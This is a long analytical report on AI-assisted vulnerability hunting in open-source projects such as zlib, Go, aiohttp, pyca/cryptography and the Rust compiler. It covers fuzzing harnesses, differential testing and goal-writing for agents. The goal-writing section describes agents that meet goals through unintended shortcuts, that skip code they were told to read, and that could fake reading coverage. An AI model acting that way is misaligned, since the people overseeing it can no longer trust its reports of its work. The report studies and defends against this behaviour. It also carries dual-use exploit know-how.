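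The report on session keys (#79851) is harder to assess. A returning client can offer a key from an earlier TLS session to save time. The server may ask the client to repeat its opening message with different settings, and the standard restricts what else may change in the repeat. Go accepts a repeat in which the identities of the offered keys have changed. BoringSSL, Google's TLS library, limits the effect of an altered repeat without comparing every field. It negotiates from the first message and ignores most of the second, though it does verify the second message's proof that the client holds the key. Whether Go's behaviour is exploitable depends on what the rest of its code does with the changed identities, and can't be determined from the report's title.

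The ML-DSA report (#79959) depends even more on the threat model. Go's signature check can accept an empty signature if the program supplies a public key that it never filled in, but a correctly written program wouldn't do that. The crash on Apple systems (#79867) could cause harm more directly, because certificates often come from strangers.

### Release and build systems

Each Python download on python.org has companion files, such as a signature for checking that nobody has altered the download. The website stores an address for each companion file, and it accepted addresses that belonged to a different download (#3010). A user who checked an installer against the wrong signature would see the check fail and might conclude that a good file was dangerous. The site also accepted new download addresses without encryption (#3011), which would let somebody on the same network alter the file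 in transit. The maintainers merged a change that validates these addresses. An attacker would probably have needed permission to edit Python's release entries to exploit either bug, which makes both less urgent.

A separate bug affected bulk deletion of release files (#3012). The issue's title describes files left behind, while Trail of Bits' launch post describes deletions that could remove files other than the intended ones. Both would happen if the site selected files from the wrong release. For example, an administrator trying to delete the files for version 3.14.1 might delete those for 3.14.0 instead. The fix restricts each deletion to the release the administrator requested.

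The engineers also found bugs in the scripts that publish a new version. One script could finish normally after adding only some of a release's files to the website (#398), so the people running it might not notice the missing files. It now stops with an error instead. Another bug made the script skip certain Windows versions of Python (#400). Both bugs could do harm without an attacker. Changes that make the scripts handle commands on remote machines more safely were still in review on 22 June.

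The change that may matter most in the long run is an automatic scan with zizmor, Trail of Bits' open-source tool for finding security mistakes in GitHub workflows (#3008). A workflow is a set of commands that GitHub runs automatically, for instance whenever somebody proposes a code change. Some workflows have access to the passwords a project uses to publish software. A typical mistake is to copy the title of a pull request directly into a command. Anyone can write a pull request, so a stranger could put their own command in the title and have GitHub run it. The engineers fixed everything zizmor flagged at python.org and set it to check future changes as well.

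### Changes that fixed no vulnerability

A fair amount of the work had little to do with security holes. One merged crypto-bigint change (#1286) lets programs save and load signed integers in standard data formats. Another RustCrypto proposal, still open at launch, would add standard identifiers for a method of encrypting messages with a public key. The engineers also clarified the confirmation message PyPI's administrators see when quarantining a package, and fixed how SimpleX calculates storage use.

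The work also included tests and documentation. pyca/cryptography had an open pull request with new test data for keys and parameters (#15017). For borp, a database library that Let's Encrypt maintains, the engineers proposed guidance on reviewing the code that generates database commands (#20). borp also had a function for updating selected columns that could reuse a stored command from an earlier call that selected different columns. A call intended to update a customer's address might have updated the phone number instead. The merged fix removed the function (#19).

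Trail of Bits wrote that "our best contributions are not even bug or security fixes." That is plausible for something like the zizmor scan, which can prevent many later mistakes, but less obvious for a clearer confirmation message. It also takes maintainers time to review these changes, so their value depends on whether the maintainers wanted them.

### Severity ratings and later CVEs

The two aiohttp CVEs are the clearest link between the first-week list and the public vulnerability databases, but the records disagree about the severity of one of them. The advisory for the cookie bug rates it 1.3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2112* (2026), a separate entry for the same bug, rates it 7.5, or High. The 7.5 is based on a complete loss of service and no loss of confidential data, which would fit a bug that crashes a server. This bug sends cookies to the wrong host, so the lower rating is much more believable.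 A company that sorted its repairs by the higher score would fix the cookie bug before the digest bug, even though the advisories rate the digest bug as more severe.

It's also unclear who should get credit for finding the digest bug. Trail of Bits includes the fix among those that followed from its private reports. Snyk's *Insufficiently Protected Credentials Affecting aiohttp package* (2026), an entry in the security company's database, credits Denys Pakizh and gives no affiliation. Pakizh may have worked on the programme or found the same bug independently. Either way, the CVE confirms that the bug was real.

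A fix merged into aiohttp also has to reach the products that include aiohttp, and their users stay exposed until distributors pass on the fix and the users install it. The Yocto Project, whose tools build Linux systems for devices such as routers, prepared its own copy of the cookie fix for the version of aiohttp it distributes. OSV's entry for the digest bug links to follow-up records from Debian and Ubuntu, among others.

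cURL's records show why a CVE in a participating project isn't automatically a result of Patch the Planet. On 14 October the project published at least seven vulnerabilities that other people had found. It credits six to Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research and one to Anthropic and a finder listed as "Luna with Claude". The maintainers rated all seven Low, including one that could reveal a password in a web address.

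OpenAI's launch post describes much more serious discoveries, including 24 working attacks that give an ordinary user greater control of a Linux computer, and more than ten exploitable vulnerabilities in the Safari browser. OpenAI presents these as part of the wider Daybreak programme, so they shouldn't be counted among Patch the Planet's findings. The two aiohttp CVEs look mild by comparison, assuming the 7.5 score for the cookie bug is a mistake. But the first-week list may understate how serious the bugs were, because coordinated disclosure would have kept the most dangerous ones off it, as it kept Calif's PHP flaw secret until October.

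## Testing by running the code: zlib and the cryptographic libraries

zlib is a library that compresses data and restores it exactly. Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler wrote it in the 1990s, and Adler still maintains it. PNG image software depends on it, and both Java and Python provide access to it, so a bug in zlib can reach a huge number of other programs. Experts have also reviewed it many times, which makes it a demanding test for a model that looks for bugs.

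In its field report of 2 July, Trail of Bits describes running GPT-5.5-Cyber on zlib through Codex's /goal feature. The engineers asked the model to find a class of bugs that is especially dangerous in compression libraries, but didn't tell it how to look. The report doesn't name the class, but the launch post gives the goal as "remotely exploitable bugs", which an attacker can use from another computer.

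The accounts differ a little on how much the engineers did. Trail of Bits writes that the model worked from start to finish without hand-holding, while OpenAI describes repeated /goal runs in which engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts. Both accounts can be true if the engineers adjusted the goal and the model chose the methods. Neither company says how many runs there were or how much the prompts changed.

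### How the model built the lab

Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the source code and flag anything suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber concluded that reading such well-reviewed code was a poor use of tokens, the units of text used to measure a model's work, and set up a fuzzing campaign instead.

Running the code was a reasonable choice for zlib, but reading it can work better elsewhere. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches code review, describes Eddie Zhang's test of several AI tools on an unpublished vulnerability in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous testing agent ran for almost 12 hours and missed the vulnerability. A model running on a local computer found it every time by reading the code file by file.

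The first job in the zlib campaign was to make errors visible. A C program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer often carries on as if nothing had happened, and a fuzzer that only watches for crashes will miss the bug. GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore compiled zlib with two error detectors:

- AddressSanitizer (ASan) puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if it touches one. In a zlib bug report on the oss-sec mailing list, for example, ASan caught an access 20 bytes before the start of a table. The reporter warned that the program might not crash without ASan and might just produce garbage.
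- UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) catches operations for which the C language defines no result, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store.

The fuzzer also needed good starting files, called seeds. zlib rejects most random data within the first few bytes, so random files rarely test the code that runs after those early checks. A fuzzer gets further by making small changes to files that are valid or nearly valid. The model chose seeds guided by zlib's existing tests for unusual cases. According to OpenAI, the system also tracked which parts of the code its inputs had reached and used this to decide which parts to target next.

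The model then wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, the functions and tools through which data enters the code. Some belong to the core library, such as inflate, which decompresses data. Others are extras distributed with zlib, such as MiniZip, which handles ZIP archives, and several wrappers in "contrib", the folder for contributed code. A bug in one of these extras affects only the people who use that extra, usually far fewer than use zlib itself.

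Finally, the model compiled several variants of the library. The compiler leaves out some of zlib's code unless a programmer asks for it. For example, the option PKZIP_BUG_WORKAROUND makes zlib tolerate certain faulty files from an old compression program. Fuzzing the standard build would never run that code. Adler has since fixed a bug that made some tables slightly too small when this option was on, though the release notes don't identify who found it.

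Trail of Bits acknowledges that each of these steps is routine for a fuzzing specialist, but the firm was impressed that the model chose them and put them in a workable order by itself.

### The harness that made writes fail

zlib already had some protection from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. The existing OSS-Fuzz harness passes random inputs to zlib's "gz" functions, which let a program read and write compressed files much like ordinary ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber's most successful harness also tested these functions, but it varied how the operating system responded to them.

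Suppose a program compresses a log and sends it to another program that reads slowly. The operating system stores the unread data up to a limit. At that limit, the system either makes the sender wait or refuses the next write, so the sender has to retry later. Engineers call this backpressure. zlib then has to track which data it has sent, and a mistake in that tracking can corrupt memory.

A fuzzer that changes only the contents of the log will rarely test this situation, because the store never fills up. A harness can create it, for instance by accepting the first 100 bytes and refusing the rest. The program is still using zlib correctly, so any memory error that follows is a bug in zlib.

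Some of this code was only about four months old at the time of the campaign. According to the copy of zlib's change log on Searchfox, Mozilla's code search site, version 1.3.2 added support in February 2026 for "non-blocking" devices, which refuse a write when they are busy. Reviewers had therefore had less time to examine the part of zlib where the model had its best results.

The field report withheld the bugs themselves until zlib could fix them. One that came out later fits the description of the harness closely, although Trail of Bits hasn't confirmed the connection. Debian's *CVE-2026-85091*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, explains how it works:

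1. A program gives zlib some data to write. zlib sets a pointer to the program's own copy of the data.
2. The write fails, and zlib returns without resetting the pointer.
3. The program writes something else. zlib uses the old pointer to work out where in its own buffer the new data should go.
4. The pointer refers to a different block of memory, so the answer is wrong and zlib writes past the end of its buffer.

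This is another stale pointer, like the ones in freenginx. Any failed write can trigger the bug, even on a blocking device. An attacker who receives compressed data from a server might be able to make a write fail by closing the connection.

OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026) at first described the flaw as affecting only the newest versions. Debian's entry traces it back to version 1.2.11, released in 2017, although in the older versions the program must also clear the error before writing again. The new feature therefore made this old flaw much easier to reach.

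### What zlib has fixed since

Adler released zlib 1.4 on 4 November 2026, about four months after the field report. In the release notes, Roelofs and Adler, in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, credit Trail of Bits with eight findings, six of which carry the firm's own numbers:

| Finding | What could go wrong | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| TOB-ZLIB-003 (CVE-2026-85091) | zlib writes past its buffer | A write fails and the program writes again |
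| TOB-ZLIB-004 | zlib reserves one byte for a buffer and later overruns it | The program tries to skip damaged data before zlib knows how big the buffer should be |
| TOB-ZLIB-008 | A file may stay open in other programs that the first one starts | The program asks zlib to prevent this |
| TOB-ZLIB-009 | zlib erases an existing file | The program asks for a new file on a system that can't guarantee one |
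| TOB-ZLIB-013 | zlib writes past its buffer | The program repeatedly inserts extra bits into the compressed data |
| TOB-ZLIB-014 | zlib reads before the start of its input | The program inserts extra bits before decompressing |
| Unnumbered, in miniunz | The tool writes files anywhere on a Windows computer | Somebody unpacks a hostile archive |
| Unnumbered, in iostream2 | The wrapper writes past its buffer | A program reads a string from a hostile file |

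The first seven have fixes. For iostream2, the release notes warn people not to use it on untrusted data and recommend a newer wrapper.

The findings are real, but most don't obviously meet the goal of remote exploitation. An attacker could exploit 004, 013 and 014 only if the calling program used zlib in an unusual way. The last two findings need only a hostile file, but they are in extras. CVE-2026-85091 is the best candidate for remote exploitation in the core library. VulnCheck's *zlib 1.2.11 through 1.3.2 Heap Buffer Overflow via Stale gzwrite Pointer* rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10 and treats it as exploitable over a network, though with difficulty.

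Others besides Trail of Bits found that vulnerability. VulnCheck credits Ali Firas and Michael Mullins, while Roelofs and Adler name a reporter called mat-mo and add that Trail of Bits found it too. The CVE became public on 3 September, two months before zlib 1.4. Debian has since fixed it in its current stable version, but its tracker still lists the previous stable version as vulnerable.

Trail of Bits also helped fix the bugs. One of its engineers made nine commits (recorded code changes) to zlib shortly before the release, according to the copy of zlib's history kept by Pigweed, a Google project for small devices. Four match findings 008, 009, 013 and 014, and two others only clarify the documentation. Adler wrote the fix for 004 himself.

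Some of the eight findings may not have come from the one-day fuzzing lab. Trail of Bits also split an audit of zlib among several agents, and the miniunz bug is a mistake in handling file names, which ASan and UBSan wouldn't normally detect. The numbering reaches at least 14, and eight or more findings aren't identified by number in the release notes. Some of these may have been duplicates or mistakes, and others may have been fixed without a credit.

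Trail of Bits promised to publish the full harness and findings once zlib released a fix, but it doesn't appear to have published them yet. The harness would show which bugs the lab can reproduce, and zlib's developers could run it against every future version.

### The crash in inflateBack

Early in the campaign, GPT-5.5-Cyber found a crash in inflateBack, a zlib decompression function that needs the calling program to supply two other functions, one to fetch more compressed data and one to take the output. zlib crashed when it tried to call a function that wasn't there.

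The crash was real, but it required the calling program to be in an extremely unlikely state. The model logged it as unreachable in practice and moved on. Based on that description, the model was right, because someone who controls only a compressed file can't remove a function from the program that opens it. The firm writes that weaker models tend to report crashes like this.

Human experts don't always agree on such cases either. The security firm 7ASecurity audited zlib in the winter before Patch the Planet. James (2026) posted the results to a mailing list in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, including a memory overflow rated High. Josefsson (2026) replied that the overflow seemed to need a version of zlib built for systems without a standard text-formatting function, and asked whether anyone knew of a real system like that. An auditor may still want to include such a bug because the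 client has paid for a thorough review, but it could easily waste the time of a maintainer who is already behind on reports.

Trail of Bits attributes the model's restraint partly to strict rules in the goal about what counted as a reportable finding. It expects an agent without such rules to produce "mountains of noise". PentesterLab's account of another project supports this. Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building an AI bug hunter, and about 80 percent of its raw findings were false positives. Adding a second agent to try to disprove each finding cut this to around 60 percent.

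But we can't tell from one good decision how often the model was right. To find out, somebody would need to review a sample of the findings it rejected and count the real vulnerabilities among them. Trail of Bits hasn't published the number of rejected findings or said whether engineers reviewed them.

inflateBack also had a more serious bug, which zlib 1.4 fixes and for which Roelofs and Adler credit Kornel Lesiński. Compressed data contains instructions such as "copy 10 bytes from 500 bytes back". If the program has produced only 200 bytes so far, there is nothing 500 bytes back, and zlib should reject the file. inflateBack could miss the error and copy whatever happened to be in that part of memory into the output. A hostile file could therefore expose leftover data.

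This bug isn't among the credited findings, even though GPT-5.5-Cyber had written a harness for inflateBack. The choice of error detectors may be one reason. ASan catches a program that goes outside its memory, but here the program may have stayed inside a block that it had reserved and never filled. The field report doesn't mention MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of unfilled memory. The release notes credit a similar bug, in which unfilled memory could end up in a compressed file, to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model.

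### Weeks of work in a day

Trail of Bits says the model built the lab in a day and estimates that a skilled researcher would need two to three weeks. If that means 10 to 15 working days, the model was 10 to 15 times as fast.

The estimate is believable, because writing a dozen harnesses by hand is slow and the firm has done a lot of this work. But no human expert built the same lab for comparison, and the people making the estimate knew how the model had done. An expert might also have written fewer harnesses and gone straight to the new code for failed writes. The right comparison would then be how long each took to find the important bugs, and the expert might have needed well under two weeks.

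The 7ASecurity audit is the nearest human comparison, though not a close one. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2026) lists ten issues, five of which the auditors classed as vulnerabilities. Besides testing the code, the auditors reviewed zlib's release process and wrote a threat model, so the audit can't confirm the size of the speed-up.

The day spent building the lab was also only part of the job. The lab existed by 22 June, and zlib 1.4 came out 135 days later. If an expert had needed three weeks to build the lab and everything else had taken just as long, the release would have come about 20 days later, making the wait roughly 15 percent longer. Adler was preparing many unrelated changes at the same time, so the bugs from the campaign may not have determined the release date. Still, users had to wait for the release or for a patched copy from their distributor, and faster fuzzing did little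 to shorten that wait.

The time saved matters more when there are many libraries to test. An engineer who used to spend three weeks on each library could set up labs for 15 in that time, if there were enough people to check the results.

### Cheaper fuzzing for attackers

Trail of Bits concludes from the zlib work that lack of skill is mostly no longer a barrier to custom fuzzing. A campaign used to require someone who could write harnesses, recognise valid uses of a library and separate real bugs from impossible crashes. Most software was protected because few attackers had these skills. Now, the firm says, skilled researchers can test many more targets, and people with little skill can start an agent and supervise it. It advises anyone who writes security-critical software to fuzz it before attackers do.

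PentesterLab similarly concluded that fuzzing would become practical against far more targets, for both defenders and attackers. It emphasized the inflateBack case because sorting crashes takes up much of an expert's time.

The zlib case supports the argument about skilled researchers fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers. Specialists chose the target, wrote the goal and supplied the rules that filtered out bad findings, and they used a model with restricted access. A better test would be to give the same task to people who have never fuzzed anything and count how many find a real vulnerability. Those who did would still have to turn it into a working attack.

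Restricting the model may not help for long, however. People outside the campaign also found CVE-2026-85091, and a model running on somebody's own computer could find the phpIPAM vulnerability. Attackers can also tolerate more false findings than maintainers can. If 99 of an agent's 100 findings are wrong, an attacker can try them all on a private copy of the software and keep the one that works, while a maintainer who receives the same 100 reports has to deal with all of them.

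Defenders have advantages too. They can ask a project's developers how the code should behave, and they can keep a harness running to catch new bugs before a release.

### Comparing cryptographic libraries

A fuzzer with ASan detects memory errors but misses a cryptographic library's acceptance of a forged message, because nothing crashes. Differential testing can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the library's results with those of other libraries.

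Every library has its own functions and data formats, and often its own programming language, so somebody has to write "glue code" that passes the same input to each library and puts the answers in a common form. For a certificate test, each piece of glue code might take a certificate and return either "accept" or "reject". A fuzzer can then generate thousands of certificates and save those for which the answers differ.

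Codex wrote this code for the Patch the Planet engineers and revised it as they worked. OpenAI says they had useful results within days, compared with weeks or months in the past. As with zlib, this is an estimate, and nobody ran a comparison.

A disagreement between libraries suggests a bug but doesn't prove one. If four libraries reject a certificate and one accepts it, the one may be wrong, or the standard may allow both answers, so someone has to read the standard to find out. The method also misses any mistake that all the libraries share.

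In an independent project, bshastry (2026) connected a single test harness to five libraries for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. The tests exposed a missing check in one of the libraries, CIRCL, but bshastry found a different missing check, in BoringSSL, by reading the code rather than by testing.

### The AES-GCM fix in pyca/cryptography

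Trail of Bits says it used differential testing to find a problem in how pyca/cryptography handles AES-GCM, a very common encryption method. The matching entry on the first-week list is a merged pull request (#14933) that makes the library report an error earlier when a program combines a short tag length with a "delayed tag".

AES-GCM encrypts a message and also computes a tag, a short value that depends on the message and the secret key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two don't match. This stops an attacker from altering messages, as long as the tag is too long to guess. A full tag has 16 bytes, but AES-GCM also allows shorter ones:

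- A one-byte tag has 256 possible values, so a random guess succeeds once in 256 tries.
- A four-byte tag has 2³² possible values, so a guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

The first successful forgery can also make later ones much easier. As Trail of Bits' *Announcing AES-GEM (AES with Galois Extended Mode)* (2024) explains, forging a message with a short tag reveals the key that AES-GCM uses to compute tags.

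pyca/cryptography has had trouble with short tags before. Gaynor (2014), in *GCM tag truncation, backwards compatibility*, called it "terrible" that the library always accepted tags as short as four bytes, and proposed that programs should have to ask for this explicitly. Then, in 2018, the project had to fix a case where even that minimum didn't apply. A program can supply the tag before decryption starts or wait until the end, and NVD's *CVE-2018-10903 Detail* records that the function for the second option didn't enforce a minimum length. An attacker could send a one-byte tag and have a 1 in 256 chance of success.

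The fix for that bug made the function compare the tag's length with a minimum that the program sets. Google's *CVE-2018-10903.patch*, a copy of the change, includes documentation that forbids setting this minimum below four bytes. The 2026 pull request seems to concern the same part of the library. "Delayed tag" probably means a tag supplied at the end, and "early error" suggests that the library didn't check the program's settings soon enough for such tags.

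If a programmer sets the minimum tag length to one byte and plans to supply the tag at the end, the library should refuse at once. If it refused only at the end, the programmer would get a confusing error, but no forged message would get through. If it never refused, each of an attacker's guesses would again have a 1 in 256 chance of success. The pull request's title doesn't show which of these happened.

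Either way, few programs are likely to have been at risk. An attacker can't choose the minimum tag length, so a programmer would have had to set an unsafe one first. pyca/cryptography advises against shortening tags, and its simpler AESGCM class accepts only full-length ones. The change is a sensible precaution, but without more details it would be a stretch to call the problem a major vulnerability.

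Comparing libraries could reveal a problem like this because they treat short tags differently. Calif's *How to format a ciphertext* gives examples from software that handles encrypted messages. GnuPG's gpgsm tool accepts four-byte tags, though the standard calls for at least 12 bytes. Bouncy Castle, another cryptographic library, checks the tag length for a related method when it encrypts but not when it decrypts, and accepts even a tag of zero bytes. Given the same message with a one-byte tag, some libraries would reject it and others would go on to check the tag.

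### The certificate disagreements

Trail of Bits says that differential testing with X.509 certificates uncovered "several" issues and that it plans to add them to x509-limbo, a shared collection of test certificates. It hasn't said how many certificates the libraries disagreed on, or which library was wrong in each case.

The first-week list includes the nine X.509 reports to Go and a proposal, still open on 22 June, for pyca/cryptography to check more strictly what a certificate allows its key to do (#15018). Any of these could have come from comparing libraries, but the list doesn't include how the engineers found each problem, and OpenAI says some of the tests came from reading the standards.

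Adding the disagreements to x509-limbo could be more useful than the individual fixes. Each disagreement would become a permanent test that maintainers of libraries outside Patch the Planet could use to check for the same mistake.

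## Setting goals for the agent and searching from known bugs

In the zlib campaign, the engineers left the method to the model but set strict rules about what counted as a finding. In its field report of 28 July 2026, Trail of Bits explains how its engineers write such instructions. It describes three techniques for using /goal and three searches that relied on it: one in the Rust compiler, one for code resembling old CVEs, and one in Keycloak.

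A badly written success condition can end a run too early or prolong it needlessly. The engineers rarely type the command themselves because Codex can set its own goal through a tool call, which the firm recommends.

The firm says its engineers arrived at the techniques independently, which would be some evidence that the techniques work. But it also says that having Codex write the goal is the most repeated tip inside the company, so some engineers may have learned it from colleagues.

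### Letting Codex write the goal

An engineer gives Codex the threat model and a rough idea of what to look for, then asks it to write the goal. The published example is for kubernetes-client, the library for controlling clusters of servers. The engineer asked in about 30 words for a goal to find one critical bug that would let a remote attacker run code on a computer using the library with normal settings. Codex expanded this into a goal of about 170 words covering what the attacker controls, which parts of the code to examine first and what evidence a finding needs.

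Trail of Bits thinks this works because Codex can describe the target and its own tendencies better than an engineer could. The claim about the target is easy to believe, since Codex can read the code before writing the goal. It's less clear how well a model can predict its own tendencies. The firm found that Codex wrote tighter goals than its engineers would, and much faster, but it didn't publish a comparison of the bugs each kind of goal led to.

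An agent can also satisfy a goal in a way nobody wanted. If the goal is to write a program that crashes a library, the agent could write one that calls the library incorrectly, which would meet the goal without revealing a vulnerability. The engineers now ask Codex to work out how a model could satisfy its draft of the goal with little effort, and to close those loopholes before the run starts. When they notice a new shortcut during a run, they rule it out in the next version of the prompt.

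Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when the engineers told it to read everything. Trail of Bits therefore built aicov, a tool that records which lines the agent has read. If an agent claims to have reviewed all 200 files in a project but opened only 120, the record will show that it skipped 80.

Trail of Bits has also released *agentcov*, which does the same job and is probably the public version of aicov. It works from the agent's commands. If the agent prints the first 200 lines of a file, the tool counts those lines as read. It separately counts lines that only appeared in search results, and it logs commands it can't interpret as unknown instead of counting a whole file as read. Files the agent never opened appear with zero coverage.

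Asymmetric Research, another security firm, built a similar tool that uses saved session files to reconstruct what the agent read. The firm used it in an audit of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Since two firms wanted this information, the problem probably isn't specific to how Trail of Bits writes prompts.

These tools are better at showing which code a review missed than at proving the review was thorough. They can show that a line of code reached the model, but not that the model analyzed it. An agent required to reach full coverage could print every file in quick succession and analyze very little of the code.

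### Describing the result and leaving the method open

The engineers advise using as many words as necessary to define the result and almost none to explain how to reach it. For example, if they want the agent to use fuzzing, they write only "use fuzzing". Telling it to extend an existing harness would prevent it from building a better one, and telling it to build a new harness could waste time if the old one was good. On zlib, the model chose its own harnesses, including the one that made writes fail.

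The kubernetes-client goal defines the result in some detail:

- The agent must find exactly one critical vulnerability that nobody has reported.
- The attacker controls only data that the library accepts from outside in normal use, such as a server's responses.
- The agent must reject any finding that requires control of the user's local settings, stolen credentials or administrator access, among other things.
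- Before accepting a candidate, the agent must search for duplicates and produce a small, safe demonstration that the attack works.
- It stops after one valid finding.

Without the exclusions, an agent could report something true but useless. For example, the settings file for a Kubernetes client can name a command to run when the user logs in. Anyone who can edit that file can run whatever they like, but they must already have access to the user's computer. An agent might well report this as a critical vulnerability if it weren't excluded.

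The goal doesn't entirely follow the firm's own advice. About a quarter of it lists places to look first, such as code that parses data, unpacks archives or starts other programs. The agent can still choose how to examine them, but the list, which Codex wrote, does much to determine where it searches.

Trail of Bits doesn't mention whether this run found anything. The October list of merged fixes has no entry rated critical, so if the agent found a critical vulnerability, its fix wasn't on that list three months later.

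A goal can fail by being too vague. One of the worst goals the firm saw was "find bugs in [X]", where [X] is a project. The agent couldn't tell when it was done, so it kept running and reporting bugs that had no practical effect.

A goal can also be too narrow. Developers often fix a bug only where somebody noticed it and miss similar mistakes elsewhere. Variant analysis uses the known bug to search for those mistakes. The engineers first gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, but it found none. They then replaced the root cause with one sentence describing the class of bug, and Codex found "numerous" bugs. The engineers reported nine of them, and maintainers had merged fixes for three by the time the field report came out.

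For example, suppose a program copies a user's name into a 64-byte space without checking the length. The exact root cause would include the function, the size of the space and the steps that lead to the overflow. The one-sentence version might be "the program copies outside data without checking that it fits", which could match many more places in the code.

Nine bugs worth reporting is a useful result, but it doesn't prove that the detailed prompt made the agent miss variants. The exact mistake may have occurred only once, leaving no variants to find, and the shorter prompt may have done better only because it covered more kinds of bugs. An engineer could test which explanation is right by running both prompts on an old version of a program in which developers later found several variants, and counting how many each prompt found. It would also help to know how many candidates the engineers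 rejected. If they rejected 12, the shorter prompt was very accurate, but if they rejected 200, it left them with a lot of checking.

The engineers also write goals that require the agent to keep searching. More than once, an agent working on heavily audited code reported "no bugs found", and the firm now treats this as an intermediate result. That makes sense for large projects, where a single pass can easily miss something. But if the code has no bug of the requested kind, the agent can never succeed, and it may eventually settle for a weak candidate. Requiring a working demonstration gives some protection against this. An engineer still has to decide when to stop the search, and the field report gives no limit.

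Trail of Bits found that the most effective aid was a file called THREAT_MODEL.md, and its engineers referred to one in almost every goal. A threat model suits this style of prompting because it defines a valid bug without saying how to find one. It can also supply exclusions, like those for kubernetes-client. But the agent will apply whatever the file contains, so a mistake in it can affect every run. If the file wrongly stated that attackers can't control a server's responses, the agent would dismiss bugs that the engineer wanted it to find.

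### Giving each agent one result

The engineers repeatedly had trouble with goals that had two objectives. During the zlib audit, Codex kept returning to the areas it had examined first and neglected the rest of the code. When the engineers added a requirement to cover more code, Codex concentrated on coverage and did poorly at finding vulnerabilities.

The two aims compete because an agent can raise coverage quickly by running each function once with harmless data, while finding a single bug may require spending a long time on one function. An agent that can make steady progress on one measure may neglect the other.

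The engineers took coverage out of the prompt and divided the work instead:

1. Codex went through the whole codebase and picked the five most promising places to attack.
2. The engineers started a separate /goal session for each place, with finding bugs as its only aim.
3. They added one session with an open-ended goal to explore whatever the other five weren't covering.

Trail of Bits says this worked "drastically better". It probably did, but the engineers changed several things at once. They went from one session to six, which may have meant several times as much computing, and they added a survey of the code before the search. Six agents with the original prompt might also have beaten one. To test whether dividing the work made the difference, you would need to give both arrangements the same amount of computing and count the confirmed bugs over several runs of each, because the same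 prompt can produce different results.

The comparison of variant prompts has the same weaknesses. The engineers were trying to find bugs, so they changed whatever seemed to be going wrong and kept what helped, which is sensible but isn't a controlled experiment. Their advice is best treated as the opinion of experienced users. A team that follows it should check whether it holds for their own model, since newer models may behave differently.

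### The Rust pipeline

The largest search in the field report combined all of this advice. Kevin Valerio, a Trail of Bits engineer, built an automated system that used old bugs to look for new ones in the compiler for the Rust programming language. The compiler turns source code into something a computer can run, and Rust's main attraction is that its compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Valerio's system found every Rust bug that the firm submitted through Patch the Planet, and Rust's maintainers assumed that a whole team was behind the reports.

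The pipeline worked as follows:

1. It downloaded every issue that Rust's maintainers had labelled P-critical, which marks bugs that they want to fix first.
2. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, read the issues and created a separate Codex session for each.
3. A "security gate" checked whether the original issue was a real vulnerability. If not, the pipeline skipped it.
4. For the remaining issues, the agent looked for a new security bug with the same root cause. It received one sentence about the risk, and no detailed account of the original failure.
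5. Two AI judges, running on different models, examined each candidate. One checked that the bug posed a real security risk. The other concentrated on the proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the bug, and on whether the bug could matter under Rust's threat model. Both had to agree.
6. A person reviewed the surviving candidates. Before drafting a report, the engineers also checked that the bug existed in Rust's own code and that nobody had already reported it.

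The gate is necessary because a bug can be urgent without affecting security. For example, a new version of the Rust compiler might reject thousands of programs that used to compile. Rust's maintainers would want to fix that immediately, but an agent looking for variants of it would probably find more inconveniences and few vulnerabilities.

Using two judges reduces false positives only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 candidates are wrong and each judge lets 20 of them through. About four will get past both judges if their errors are unrelated, but all 20 will if their errors are identical. Using different models as judges should help, although models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes.

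Requiring both judges to accept a bug also means losing some real ones. If each judge accepts 90 percent of real bugs and their errors are unrelated, about 81 percent will pass both. The loss is probably worth it for a programme that promises not to waste maintainers' time.

Another AI-assisted search of Rust code relied more heavily on demonstrations. The researcher describes discarding or downgrading any candidate that lacked a working proof of concept, in a message published by the security project Openwall (2026). The researcher considers this the main quality check and attributes most of the noise in AI-assisted security work to findings based only on reading code. The bugs found included crashes, inputs that made programs extremely slow, and ordinary logic errors. Six of the bugs were in Codex itself.

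Valerio's pipeline has a similar safeguard in the judge that examines the proof of concept, though the field report doesn't specify whether that judge ran the program or only read it. The report also omits the number of candidates at each stage. With those numbers, other projects could tell which steps helped most. A small project might be able to copy the pipeline with very little human review if the judges removed nearly all the false positives, but not if the human reviewer removed most of them.

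### The soundness hole and the miscompilation

Trail of Bits singles out two of the Rust bugs, a soundness hole and a miscompilation, without describing either in detail.

A soundness hole is a gap in the compiler's safety checks. For example, a program might delete a list of customers and then use a reference to the first one, the same kind of mistake as the stale pointers in freenginx. A C compiler will often accept this program. Rust's compiler should reject it, unless the programmer has marked that part of the code "unsafe" to take responsibility for it. With a soundness hole, the compiler accepts some version of the mistake in code that is supposed to be safe.

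Such holes are worrying mainly because programmers rely on the guarantee. A reviewer looking for memory errors in a Rust program will usually concentrate on the unsafe parts and could miss an error elsewhere. Rust's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug, describes these bugs as obscure and says they have rarely if ever affected systems in real use, but warns that one of them will probably become the basis for an attack if they stay unfixed.

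A miscompilation is a different kind of failure, in which the compiler translates correct source code into a program that does something else. *Announcing Rust 1.98.1* (Rust, 2026) describes an example that isn't linked to Trail of Bits. Programs often choose a function while they are running. A drawing program, for instance, might use a table to look up the function for drawing a circle or a square. In some circumstances, the compiler put an empty address in such a table instead of a function's address. A program that tried to call that function could crash or behave unpredictably.

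Miscompilations are hard to find because the fault isn't visible in the source code. They can also be widespread, since the same fault may appear in every program that contains the affected pattern and was built with that version of the compiler. But an attacker can benefit only if the fault affects code that matters for security, such as a check on a password or on the length of an input.

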